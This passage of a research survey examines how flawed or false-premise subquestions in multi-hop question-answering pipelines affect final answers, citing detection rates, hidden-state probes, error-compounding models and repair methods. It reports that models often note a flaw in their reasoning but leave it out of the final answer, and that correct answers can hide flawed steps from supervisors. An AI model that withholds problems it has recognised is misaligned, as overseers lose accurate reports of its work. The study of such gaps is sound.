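To measure false alarms, Chen, Wu and Chang also used 400 pairs of requests, each with a sound version and a flawed one. The models identified 49.45% of the flaws and wrongly objected to 0.55% of the sound requests, so their objections were nearly always right.

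Models behave very differently when researchers ask them directly whether a premise is true. Suppose again that 13 of every 100 questions have a false premise. At the rates in *RPCBench*, models would correctly object to about six questions and wrongly object to fewer than one. With the explicit check described earlier, Gemini correctly rejected about 12 premises and wrongly rejected about 21. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different material, but it suggests that an unprompted objection is strong evidence of a flaw, and that an answer format with no room for objections loses useful information. Wang and colleagues also found that weak explicit checks make answers to ordinary questions worse.

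Over the whole collection of 4,623 flawed requests, how often the models noticed a flaw depended heavily on its type.

| What is wrong with the request | Number of requests | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out something needed to choose an item | 1,300 | 10.0% |
| It contradicts itself or the data in the prompt | 1,867 | 62.9% |
| It relies on information that the data lacks | 1,020 | 76.8% |
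| It asks for something the assistant cannot or should not do | 436 | 67.2% |

Requests that leave something out lower the average. Without them, the models detected about 68% of the flaws. The contradictions are the closest match to false-premise subquestions, because in both cases something in the question conflicts with the evidence. Here, however, the evidence was already in the prompt, so an isolated node without a search tool would have a harder task.

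Requests with missing information resemble subquestions that have lost a constraint. One pair of requests is about which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting. The sound version specifies a limit of at least 500 pounds, while the flawed version only requires that the bench support the user and the weights. The models usually treated such flawed requests as complete and picked an item. A node that received "Which African American played in MLB?" would probably also name one player, even though many would fit.

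One result from the same study supports isolation. The researchers removed data unrelated to the flaw from 400 requests but kept the facts needed to notice it. The models' average score for detecting, explaining and handling flaws rose from 0.53 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Isolation also shortens the prompt, so it could make a false premise easier to notice, provided the fact that contradicts the premise remains in the prompt or the node can look it up.

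The phrasing of a question also affects how often a model accepts a false claim. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured the accuracy of responses to queries about false claims at five levels of presupposition, from 0 to 4.

| Model | Accuracy at level 0 | Accuracy at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, reasoning off | 72.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning effort | 78.8% | 29.6% |
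| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning off | 74.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning on | 80.0% | 55.2% |

Both models could handle most of the false claims at level 0, so much of the loss at level 4 comes from how the query presents the claim, not from missing knowledge. A decomposer makes a similar change when it turns "Did an American company manufacture Lost Gravity?" into "Which American company manufactured Lost Gravity?" The study did not test this rewording, but its results suggest that such a change can make a node less likely to object. Reasoning before answering helped both models, more at level 4 than at level 0, but a large gap between the levels remained.

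### Answers to false premises look as confident as others

A system might discard the model's low-confidence answers instead of relying on the model to object. This can catch a false premise only if the premise lowers the model's confidence.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2023) is the standard collection for testing this. It contains 8,466 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators compared each question with its most upvoted reply and recorded any false presupposition that the reply corrected. They found false presuppositions in about a quarter of the questions. For example, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" presupposes that power plants store current, which they don't. The first two annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a question had a false presupposition, and a third annotator settled the rest. Some labels are therefore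 debatable, so even an excellent detector would not match all of them.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 questions from CREPE, 500 sound and 500 with false presuppositions. Wagner trained a simple detector on measures of each model's confidence and compared it with other signals. The confidence measures were the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer and its uncertainty about the first word. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

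| Signal used to detect a false presupposition | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's estimate, before answering, that it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| The model's estimate, after answering, that its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| The model's reply when asked whether the premises are sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words in the question, without using the model | 0.59 |
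| The model's hidden state, with a trained detector | 0.69–0.73 |
| The model's hidden state, compared with class averages | 0.74–0.78 |

A model's confidence in its answer was almost useless for detecting flawed questions. A detector based only on which words appeared in the question did slightly better. Asking the models about the premises helped most of them, but only a little. Qwen2.5-7B rated nearly every question as sound, with average soundness scores of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with false presuppositions.

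The last two rows use the hidden state, the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the question. These numbers contained more information about the premise than anything in the model's answers. Some of the information a node would need to object is therefore present in the model but does not reach its answer.

Confidence does help detect other errors. On SelfAware, a different collection, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions about real and made-up countries, confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident about names it identified as fictional. A confidence threshold might therefore catch a subquestion about a nonexistent roller coaster, but it would be less likely to catch one that falsely describes a real coaster, such as "Which American company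 manufactured Lost Gravity?"

CREPE's false presuppositions differ in type from those in a decomposer's subquestions. Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of them, and most concerned what something does, what it is like or how two facts are related. Only 6% were false assumptions that something exists, the type that a "which" question adds. Subquestions also tend to concern single facts, which models judge better than complicated claims. A node might therefore do better on subquestions than these scores suggest, at least if its prompt allowed it to object.

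### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Some models write down the problem with a question in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. Chen, Wu and Chang examined 31,172 responses from seven models whose reasoning they could read. The reasoning identified the flaw in about 79% of the responses, but in 26.9% of those, or 6,625 responses, the final answer left it out. GPT-5.5 had the lowest omission rate, at 19.9%. When the request lacked necessary information, the omission rate across the models was 73.2%.

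This gap could be worse for a node in a pipeline. The users in *RPCBench* received full replies, in which a model had space to mention a problem. A node that may return only one to three words has to drop everything else it wrote, so the decomposer never receives any warning in the node's reasoning.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for a similar gap inside the network. They paired answerable mathematics and programming questions with ones that have no answer because they break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a typical wrong response was 0. They recorded the hidden states of eleven models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, before the models produced any text.

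To find a signal of impossibility, they first removed the main patterns of variation among the answerable questions, such as topic and format. They then computed the direction

d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖,

where μ_U is the average hidden state for impossible questions and μ_A is the average for answerable ones. How closely a new question's hidden state lines up with d then indicates whether the question is impossible. This separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.939. The models had the information and answered anyway.

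Du and Hu then tested whether this signal is related to how models refuse harmful requests. Earlier research found that such refusals depend largely on a single direction in the hidden state. If models used the same mechanism for impossible questions, the two directions should be nearly parallel, with a cosine close to 1. The average cosine was 0.087, so they were almost perpendicular. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does not necessarily make it better at rejecting impossible questions.

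Amplifying the signal can change the model's behaviour. The researchers added d to the hidden state, or subtracted it, while the model was writing. In the clearest cases, this changed whether the model treated a question as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than using a random direction did. They conclude that the models recognise the impossibility but don't use that information when deciding whether to decline. They assigned most of the labels for this part with a language model's help, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

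The explanation applies best to subquestions that require an impossible calculation. Suppose a decomposer generates the subquestion "What was the team's average attendance per home game?" for a team that played no home games. A calculator would return an error, but a language model might return a number. Du and Hu limit their claim to questions that break formal rules and exclude false premises about the world. In Wagner's results, the hidden state gave a much weaker signal for false premises. A node that accepts a false premise may not have detected that the premise is false, whereas a node that answers an impossible calculation more often has the information that the calculation is impossible but doesn't use it.

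### Newer models and small nodes

Models have become much better at objecting to false premises, but those of early 2026 still miss many. In *RPCBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 60.0% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, detected 22.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter version detected 19.1%. Recent open models have caught up with the commercial ones. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, detected 59.8%.

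Anthropic tests whether models reject false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model was honest about the premise in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Mythos Preview was the newest of the three, and models released since then may do better. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores can't be compared with those in its earlier reports.

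The model that answers subquestions is often not the strongest in the system. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, a searcher with 1.7 billion parameters did nearly as well as a much larger one, which gives designers a reason to save money by using a small model. But those experiments measured final answers, not how often a searcher objected to a bad subquestion. If small models object less, a small searcher could perform well on sound subquestions and still answer more of the flawed ones without objecting.

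Small models vary widely in how often they confidently answer questions with false premises. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave 110 such questions to Apple's on-device language model for app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. The model answered 69.1% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Among three other models of similar size, the rate was 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B. Apple's model also declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it was not cautious in general.

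Differences in how the models ran may account for part of the gap. Apple's model used guided decoding, which forces the output into a fixed structure, while the others ran through an online service. The audit did not test whether the fixed structure made Apple's model more likely to accept a false premise. If the structure did have that effect, the same could happen to any node that must return its answer in a predefined field.

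## How a flawed subquestion affects the final answer

A flawed subquestion can make the final answer wrong even if every later call works correctly. It can also be harmless, because systems sometimes reach the right answer through wrong steps. Systems often answer comparison questions correctly despite an error along the way, but they seldom do so when the answer is a name. Errors in the decomposition itself seem especially likely to make the final answer wrong. Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, examined 1,500 runs of a search agent and found that only about 4 of the 84 runs with a wrong decomposition ended in a correct answer.

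### The Montgomerie case, call by call

In the Montgomerie case, Cai and colleagues' search agent should have named Hugh Montgomerie's paternal grandmother, Margaret Montgomerie, but it named his maternal grandmother, Helenor Hay. Qwen3-1.7B was both the main agent and the searcher, and Qwen3-32B wrote the final answer.

The main agent starts with the original question and instructions that include using the exact relations in that question. However, it asks who Hugh's mother was instead of who his father was. All the later errors follow from this substitution.

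The searcher receives only this subquestion and correctly reports Anne Livingstone. Its instructions require it to keep the relations in the request, so looking up the father instead would have violated them.

The main agent can now see the original question, its own subquestion and the report, so it could notice the mismatch. Instead, it asks who Anne Livingstone's parents were. That would be a sensible second step in finding a maternal grandmother, so the agent is still following its first misreading. The searcher correctly reports the parents, including Helenor Hay. The main agent then stops, although it has used at most two of its four allowed rounds.

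Qwen3-32B receives the original question and both subquestions with their reports, and answers "Helenor Hay". It is much larger than the model that made the mistake, and it had enough information to detect the mistake, because the question contains the word "paternal" and the reports trace the mother's family. It probably couldn't have found Margaret Montgomerie in those reports, but it could have pointed out that they covered the wrong side of the family.

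| Output | Verdict without the original question | Verdict with the original question |
|---|---|---|
| "Who was Hugh's mother?" | Clear and answerable | Wrong parent |
| Anne Livingstone | Correct | Correct, but not needed |
| "Who were Anne Livingstone's parents?" | Clear and answerable | Wrong side of the family |
| Anne's parents, including Helenor Hay | Correct | Correct, but not needed |
| Final answer: Helenor Hay | Cannot judge | Wrong |

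Someone who checked only the subquestion answers would find two out of two correct in both this run and the successful run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as main agent.

The main agent in this system could have gone back and asked about the father, but other designs don't allow this. In *GRASP*, a 2026 system that answers subquestions in order of dependence, a sub-agent can repeat its own search, but nothing can change its answer once it has committed to one. *GRASP* (2026) lists this as a limitation: later sub-agents receive the wrong answer and use their full budget on a chain that can no longer be correct.

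*THOR* (2026) calls the build-up of such mistakes error accumulation and suggests that a drop in verification scores from one hop to the next can reveal it. In the Montgomerie run, scores that measured only whether the evidence supported each answer would not have dropped.

### A simple model for larger trees

The Montgomerie question needs only one split, into two subquestions. A harder task may need a tree in which subquestions are split again, and each split is another chance to go wrong. Suppose each split is valid with probability v, independently of the others, and the tree contains N splits. All of them are valid with probability

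vᴺ.

For v, take 0.858, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's decompositions that passed the manual audit by Madhwal and colleagues. If every question splits into three, a tree with L levels of splitting has

N = 1 + 3 + … + 3ᴸ⁻¹ = (3ᴸ − 1) / 2

splits. Some flaws do no damage, either because a later step catches them or because the answer comes out right anyway. If h is the share of such flaws, the chance that the tree contains no damaging flaw is

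(1 − (1 − h)(1 − v))ᴺ.

| Levels of splitting | Splits | Subquestions at the bottom | All splits valid | No damaging flaw, if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

An error rate that seems acceptable for one split is therefore far too high for thirteen. To have a 90% chance of no damaging flaw in the largest tree, a system would have to catch or tolerate about 94% of its flaws.

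These figures depend on assumptions that don't quite hold, and the most doubtful is that each split is valid or flawed independently of the others. A model that misreads "paternal" once will probably misread it again, and some questions are harder to split at every step. Suppose each split is valid 95% of the time in half of all trees and 76.6% of the time in the other half. The average is still 0.858, but the chance that all thirteen splits are valid rises from 14% to 27%, because more of the flaws are in the harder trees. If the splits in a tree were always all valid or all invalid, the chance would stay at 86% for a tree of any size.

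The model also uses the same v at every level, although subquestions near the bottom are shorter and should be easier to split. If v were 0.858 at the top, 0.93 at the next level and 0.97 at the third, all thirteen splits would be valid 52% of the time. But v might not rise this much, because subquestions lower in the tree may have lost more of the original context, and a decomposer may split questions that are already simple enough, as Linders and Tomczak's sometimes did.

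The success rate for each split is also uncertain. It comes from one model's complete plans for benchmark questions, which is a somewhat different task from splitting a question into three parts within a tree. A newer model would probably do better. Even for the audited model, the plausible range is 78% to 91%, which puts the chance that all thirteen splits are sound anywhere from 4% to 29%.

Finally, the model accounts only for errors from bad splits. If nodes answer each of the 27 bottom subquestions correctly 95% of the time, all 27 answers are correct in only 25% of trees, and combining the answers can add more errors. Wide trees can therefore fail often even when every split is perfect.

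Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, use a fuller version of this model. They measure accuracy separately for splitting a problem, solving the smallest parts and merging the solutions, then estimate the accuracy of the whole procedure from these. In their tests, Llama 3 70B often carried a mistake from a subproblem into the parent problem when it merged the solutions, although they invited it in the merging prompt to fix any mistakes it found.

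Comparing recursive splitting with methods that don't use recursion is fairer than comparing it with perfection. On a task that required joining letters from a list of words, recursive splitting did not help with short lists. It overtook least-to-most prompting somewhere between 20 and 50 words, because the accuracy of that simpler method fell faster as the lists grew. Recursive splitting can therefore still be the more accurate method despite its many chances for error. Splitting a list of words is mechanical, though, so with questions about the world, recursion might not help until the problems are much longer.

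### Measurements from deeper trees

Real systems that split questions over several levels do much better than vᴺ predicts, at least under favourable conditions. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Its system first tries to answer a question from retrieved passages. If the passages don't support an answer, it splits the question in two, answers the part that the other depends on, and repeats the procedure for up to four levels. A separate call, the verifier, compares each split with the question it came from and may repair it once.

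To test larger trees, Kim and colleagues built 400 questions that each require two to five facts and forced the system to split them. They ran the same questions with gold subquestions for comparison. A question that requires m facts needs m − 1 two-way splits, so the simple model can also be used to predict the results.

| Facts required | Correct with Hi-Q's own splits | Correct with gold subquestions | All splits valid, if v = 0.858 |
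|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 100% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 97% | 54% |

On questions that combined five facts, the system lost two percentage points by using its own splits, while under the model the loss could have been 46. The gap is partly due to the test questions. The researchers assembled them from separate facts and supplied one correct passage and three distracting ones for each, which made both splitting and searching easier than usual. Still, the result shows that more splits need not lead to many more errors when it is clear where to split the question.

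The combining step was more fragile. With gold subquestions and the same passages, the system scored 98.5% when it combined the answers two at a time and 71.0% when it combined them all at once. Decomposition errors did not contribute to the lower score.

On ordinary questions, Hi-Q's verifier repaired between 14.8% and 18.8% of the splits, depending on the collection. This is close to the 14.2% of plans that failed the manual audit, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the verifier may have "repaired" some splits that were fine. Removing the verifier lowered F1 on MuSiQue only slightly, from 57.2 to 56.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The loss was 0.6 points for two-hop questions, 0.8 for three-hop and 1.0 for four-hop. This increase would be expected if errors compound with depth, but the differences are small enough to be partly chance.

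A rough calculation shows that few repairs changed the score. Hi-Q split 45.2% of the MuSiQue questions and repaired 14.8% of those splits, or about 67 per 1,000 questions if each question counts once. A loss of 0.7 points equals 7 answers per 1,000 going from fully right to fully wrong. For the other 60 or so, the system may have answered correctly despite a bad split, which would show tolerance of flawed subquestions, but the original split may also have been valid, or the system may have got the question wrong even with the repair.

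Kim and colleagues also had Hi-Q write up to three different decompositions of each original question, follow each one separately and take a majority vote. With the complete MuSiQue corpus, exact match rose from 37.4% with one decomposition to 39.0% with three, at 2.6 times the cost. They infer from this small gain that early decomposition errors rarely survive to the final answer. Another possible explanation is that three decompositions by one model may all contain the same misreading, which voting can't correct. For example, Qwen3-1.7B could easily write a search for Hugh's mother in all three attempts at the Montgomerie question.

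The Hi-Q paper's explanation of why bad splits do little harm is more convincing for some flaws than for others. If the corpus doesn't contain the answer to a subquestion, Hi-Q marks it as unresolved, then splits it further or goes on without it, so no wrong answer enters the chain. Hi-Q recognised 49 of 50 questions that had been altered to make them unanswerable, so it should be well protected from false-premise subquestions. But a misframed subquestion can be answerable. The passages would fully support "Anne Livingstone" as the answer to "Who was Hugh Montgomerie's mother?", so only the verifier protects Hi-Q from a subquestion like this one.

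### How the right answer can survive a wrong step

A model can get a fact wrong and still answer a comparison question correctly, because such questions have few possible answers. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers*, asked GPT-4 to write down the facts behind each answer, then checked the facts by hand. When asked whether Ivan Foster or Ian Paisley was born first, GPT-4 gave Foster's birth year as 1934 instead of 1943. Its answer was still right because Paisley was born in 1926.

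GPT-4 answered 57 of 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA correctly, but 18 of those answers relied on at least one wrong fact. On HotpotQA, which has fewer comparison questions, 8 of 58 correct answers did. More than 90% of the correct answers that relied on wrong facts were to questions that involved a comparison. Of 14 correct answers to questions that require identifying a person and then comparing dates, 10 had the wrong person or a similar error in the intermediate step, but the dates happened to fall in the right order.

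The same arithmetic applies to misframed subquestions. Suppose the question is which of two films has the older director, and the decomposer asks for the producers instead. If the producers' ages are unrelated to the directors', the system will still name the right film about half the time. An open question has many possible answers, so a wrong subquestion is much less likely to lead to the right one by chance. In one example from Ishii and colleagues, GPT-4 named the wrong father for Ernest Gottlieb but still happened to give the right birthplace, Dessau.

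The final model call can also make up for poor subquestions if it has plenty of other information. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, trained a model to split HotpotQA questions without human examples, and some of the subquestions were clumsy. For the question of whether Coldplay and the singer Pierre Bouvier are from the same country, one subquestion was "Where are Coldplay and Coldplay from?" The answering model still returned a sentence about a British band, which gave the system the information it needed.

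In another of their examples, the original question asks how many copies a particular story by Roald Dahl sold, but the subquestion was only "How many copies of Roald Dahl's?" The system retrieved a sentence about all of Dahl's books and gave its figure, more than 250 million, as the final answer. A system can therefore use the answer to an imperfect subquestion even when that answer doesn't address the original question.

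In this system the subquestions served mainly to find useful sentences. Perez and colleagues raised F1 from 77.0 to 80.1 by adding the subquestions with their answer sentences, and to 80.2 by keeping only the sentences. Even questions drawn at random from a large collection, with names from the original question substituted where possible, brought F1 to 78.4. The last model could still do well with such loose subquestions because it also had the original question and ten paragraphs of text, two of which contained the facts. In Cai and colleagues' system the last model has only the reports, so it has little else to use if a search is for the wrong person.

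In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested three systems of the time on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and their hand-checked subquestions. When a system got the whole question right, it got at least one of the two subquestions wrong 50% to 60% of the time. For example, one question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999, but when asked for the film, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues think the systems often found answers by matching nearby words, without working through the steps.

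Some of those errors are due to strict scoring, which marks "City of Angels" wrong if the reference answer is "City of Angels (film)". With a more lenient rule, the range falls to between 38% and 49%.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which adds a further step to two-hop questions, such as finding the date one week after somebody's father was born. Each full question comes with five related ones that cover parts of it, including the individual hops. GPT-4 answered 110 of 150 full questions correctly (73.3%), but it answered the full question and all the related ones correctly in only 58 cases (38.7%). Nearly half of its correct final answers therefore came with at least one wrong answer to a part.

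The 38.7% figure understates the model's ability because getting six answers right in a row is hard. A model with 90% accuracy on each would do it only 53% of the time if its errors were independent. More importantly for pipelines, neither Tang and colleagues nor Schnitzler and colleagues fed the wrong answers into later steps; they tested each question separately. Their results show that a model can answer the whole question without being able to answer every part, but not that a pipeline would recover after one of its nodes returned a wrong answer such as *True Lies*.

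### Which errors survive

The runs that Jeon and colleagues examined are better evidence about recovery, because each error occurred in the same run that produced the final answer. The agent, Search-R1, writes its reasoning and searches in one continuous text. People labelled 500 runs from each of three collections, with suggestions from a language model. The counts below are calculated from the percentages reported for all runs and for correct runs.

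| Main error in the run | Runs | Runs with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Made a claim with no evidence | 247 | 91 (37%) |
| Based a claim on an irrelevant document | 435 | 75 (17%) |
| Had the right document but reasoned wrongly | 116 | 14 (12%) |
| Split the question wrongly | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| Repeated failed searches | 131 | 1 (1%) |

An agent that makes an unsupported claim may be relying on something it learned in training, and the claim may be true, whereas an agent that splits the question wrongly looks for the wrong information. This probably explains much of the difference between 37% and 5%. The type of question may explain some of the rest. Errors on comparison questions are less likely to make the final answer wrong, but these questions are also easy to split, so flawed decompositions would tend to occur on other questions, where errors matter more.

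With only 84 cases, the true survival rate for wrong decompositions could plausibly be between 2% and 12%. It could also be higher if the annotators missed harmless flaws in runs that ended well or put them in another category. If the measured rate is accurate, the assumption that half of all flaws are caught or harmless seems far too generous. With h = 0.05 in the simple model, the chance of no damaging flaw in thirteen splits is 15%, compared with 14% for a system that tolerates no flaws.

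Hi-Q's results seem to show the opposite, but the two systems handle bad splits differently. Hi-Q checks each split and refuses to answer subquestions that its passages don't support, whereas Search-R1 has no separate step for either. The number of subquestions matters too. In *From Query to Logic*, answers were worst when the list had one subquestion too few, but only 12.4% of lists had that flaw, while 39.2% had one too many. A system that mostly asks unnecessary subquestions will appear more tolerant of flaws than one that asks the wrong subquestions.

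### Correct answers as evidence about the steps

Tolerance of flawed steps raises accuracy but makes oversight harder. If every flawed step led to a wrong answer, a supervisor could infer from a correct answer that the steps were sound. The more often the model still answers correctly despite flawed steps, the weaker that inference becomes.

In the simple model, a correct answer can be weak evidence that every split was valid. Suppose half of all flaws are harmless and no step catches any. A tree with thirteen splits then has no damaging flaw 38% of the time, but all its splits are valid only 14% of the time. So only about 36% (0.14 / 0.38) of the trees without a damaging flaw have entirely valid splits, and the rest contain at least one harmless flaw. For a single split the figure is 92%, so a correct answer is much better evidence that a small decomposition is valid than that a large one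 is.

In Jeon and colleagues' study, few runs with a wrong decomposition ended in a correct answer. About 531 of the 1,500 runs were answered correctly, and about 344 of those contained no error. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has many comparison questions, only 45% of the correct answers came from error-free runs. The errors in the other correct runs were rarely wrong decompositions. But someone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether a run contained an error, or which kind.

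Testing can miss these errors when the test questions differ from the ones users ask. Suppose a decomposer does well in tests on comparison questions, partly because wrong dates often leave the order unchanged. If users then ask for names and places, the same errors will produce wrong answers. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states more generally that accuracy on final answers cannot separate sound reasoning from memorised answers or from chains whose errors cancel. In the Lake Wales demonstration, for example, a second mistake undid the first.

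A correct final answer may be even weaker evidence of good subquestions when the model is stronger, because stronger models can answer more questions without following the steps. Without search, GPT-4o-mini matched the reference answer for 13.1% of MuSiQue questions and GPT-5 for 25.0%. Kim and colleagues noticed that when GPT-5 rewrote subquestions, it often filled in names that the system had never retrieved, so they used the weaker model for their main experiments. A name supplied from memory can lead to a correct answer despite a bad decomposition, which makes the flaw harder to see.

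Newer models show a related gap between final answers and intermediate results outside question answering. *MAMath-Bench* (2026) tests groups of models that work together on mathematics problems with images. GPT-5.4 had high accuracy on final answers but covered relatively few of the expected intermediate results, while Qwen3-Omni covered more of them and got fewer final answers right. A missing intermediate result isn't necessarily an error, since a model may skip a step or find another route, but it would still leave a supervisor with less to check.

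Training can reinforce flawed steps in the same way. Many search agents learn by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final answer. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) points out that this also reinforces runs where a flawed search happens to lead to the correct answer. The paper trained a separate model to judge each step and used its judgments to help choose which steps the agent learned from. Without these judgments, average exact match across five collections fell from 34.5% to 32.7%. On MuSiQue, which has the longest chains, the difference was only 0.2 points.

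## Ways to catch and repair flawed subquestions

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the subquestions were sound, so a system that depends on sound steps has to check the subquestions themselves. It can check them when the decomposer writes them, when a node answers them, or when the final answer is ready. Looking up a subquestion's assumptions can expose a false premise but not misframing. To find misframing, the system can compare the subquestions with the original question, although this does not catch false premises in the user's own question. Most gains measured so far are small, and some premise checks have made answers to sound questions worse.

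### Rewriting subquestions to remove presuppositions

The earliest repair changes the wording of a subquestion before any node answers it. Roy Dipta and Ferraro added it to their claim-verification method because the first call wrote questions such as "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" A second call rewrites each question so that it takes less for granted. This one becomes:

1. Was there an Oscar in 1928?
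2. If there was, has any Bollywood movie won it?
3. If one has, which one?

In a final call, the language model receives the evidence and all the questions, and outputs whether the evidence supports the claim. The rewriting step replaces "Which x is such that C(x)?" with "Is there an x such that C(x)?" and adds a question about the name of x only if the answer is yes.

To measure the effect, they compared direct verification, verification guided by the first call's questions, and verification guided by the rewritten questions. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on refuted claims. BioNLI contains biomedical claims, and WICE contains claims from Wikipedia. SG1, SG2 and MiniCheck are three wordings of the verification prompt.

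| Collection and prompt | Direct | Split into questions | Split and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, SG1 | 72.34 | 76.72 | 77.73 |
| BioNLI, SG2 | 73.74 | 76.57 | 76.57 |
| BioNLI, MiniCheck | 77.58 | 78.04 | 78.32 |
| WICE, SG1 | 73.41 | 78.23 | 76.42 |
| WICE, SG2 | 76.36 | 79.32 | 79.03 |
| WICE, MiniCheck | 80.70 | 81.72 | 82.25 |

Splitting accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With the SG1 prompt on BioNLI, splitting added 4.4 points and rewriting added another 1.0. Across the six rows, splitting added 2.7 points on average, while the gains and losses from rewriting cancelled out. With OpenAI's o4-mini on 300 of the BioNLI claims, rewriting added 0.8 to 0.9 points under each prompt, but those scores varied by more than a point between runs. Roy Dipta and Ferraro conclude that removing presuppositions helps in every setting, which is true compared with direct verification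 but not compared with splitting alone.

An average over all claims may understate how much rewriting helps the few questions with false presuppositions. If most of the generated questions had true presuppositions, rewriting them could only make the list longer. A fairer test would score the questions with false presuppositions separately.

The method also might not work as well in a pipeline with nodes. The main experiment did not use a separate call to answer the questions, and adding one often lowered the score. The researchers suspect that wrong intermediate answers misled the verifier. An isolated node would also have trouble with the second question above, because "it" refers to something in the first. The program would have to replace "it" with what the word refers to, and stop after a "no".

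A node could reasonably answer yes to the question about 1928, because the first Oscars ceremony took place in 1929 but honoured films from 1927 and 1928. The next question would still expose the error, since no Bollywood movie won.

Removing presuppositions can't repair a misframed subquestion. "In what country does Lost Gravity stand?" would still be about the amusement park. This rewriting also doesn't restore a condition that the decomposer left out. On WICE, the generated questions covered 87% to 89% of the parts into which people had divided the claims, according to a language-model judge. Because the rewriting happens before any answers arrive, it can't catch a premise that becomes false when the program inserts a wrong name.

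### Giving the decomposer retrieved text

A decomposer has to guess less if it is given a relevant page before it writes subquestions. For the Lost Gravity question, a page that names Mack Rides as the manufacturer would let it write "Which country is Mack Rides from?" directly, and should make it less likely to write "Which American company".

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, used 500 MuSiQue questions, each with about 20 candidate paragraphs, to measure how much a subquestion's wording affects recognition of the right evidence. Kumar turned questions into statements with the answer left open, so "Who directed Inception?" became "a person directed Inception". A small model then scored how strongly each paragraph implied the statement. The AUROC from these scores is the chance that the paragraph needed for a later hop scored higher than one that was not needed.

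| Statement built from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original question | 0.546 |
| A subquestion that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from the question alone | 0.533 |
| A subquestion that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from the question and the top retrieved paragraph | 0.637 |
| The gold subquestion | 0.840 |
| The gold subquestion with its answer filled in | 0.936 |

When given the original question, the model could hardly distinguish the right paragraph from the others, because that question does not name the entity in the later hop. It did well with the gold subquestion. Subquestions that the model wrote without reading anything were no better than the original question, but when it read one retrieved paragraph first, its subquestions closed 31% of the gap to the gold subquestion.

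Bad splitting doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. The gold subquestions had the correct earlier answers filled in, whereas Qwen had to find the name in the paragraph. Its subquestions helped only when that paragraph was the right one, with an AUROC of 0.661 on those 389 questions and 0.546 on the other 111. They also helped much more on two-hop questions (0.710) than on those with three or four hops (0.556 and 0.560). Kumar requested a single follow-up question in the prompt, but that request is ambiguous when several hops remain. Writing one subquestion after each search might therefore work better, but Kumar did not test this.

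The benefit came from using the text to write a more specific question, not simply from adding it to the original question. When Kumar attached all or part of the top paragraph to the question, the AUROC for paragraphs containing the answer rose by only 0.034 on average across three collections.

Retrieved text should help most with missing names and with false premises that the text contradicts. It helps less with misread relations. For example, a page about Hugh Montgomerie might list both of his parents, so a decomposer that misread "paternal grandmother" and asked for his mother instead of his father would still find an answer.

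Finding evidence can also conflict with catching misframing. Kumar tested a filter that kept a paragraph only if it seemed to answer the original question. The filter lowered exact match by 13.4 points on HotpotQA and by 11.2 on two-hop MuSiQue questions compared with no filter, since a single paragraph rarely answers a multi-hop question. Kumar therefore recommends judging paragraphs against the subquestion. But if the subquestion were "Who was Hugh's mother?", a page that names Anne Livingstone would pass that test. A system that judges evidence this way needs a separate step to compare the subquestion with the original question.

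### Comparing the plan with the original question

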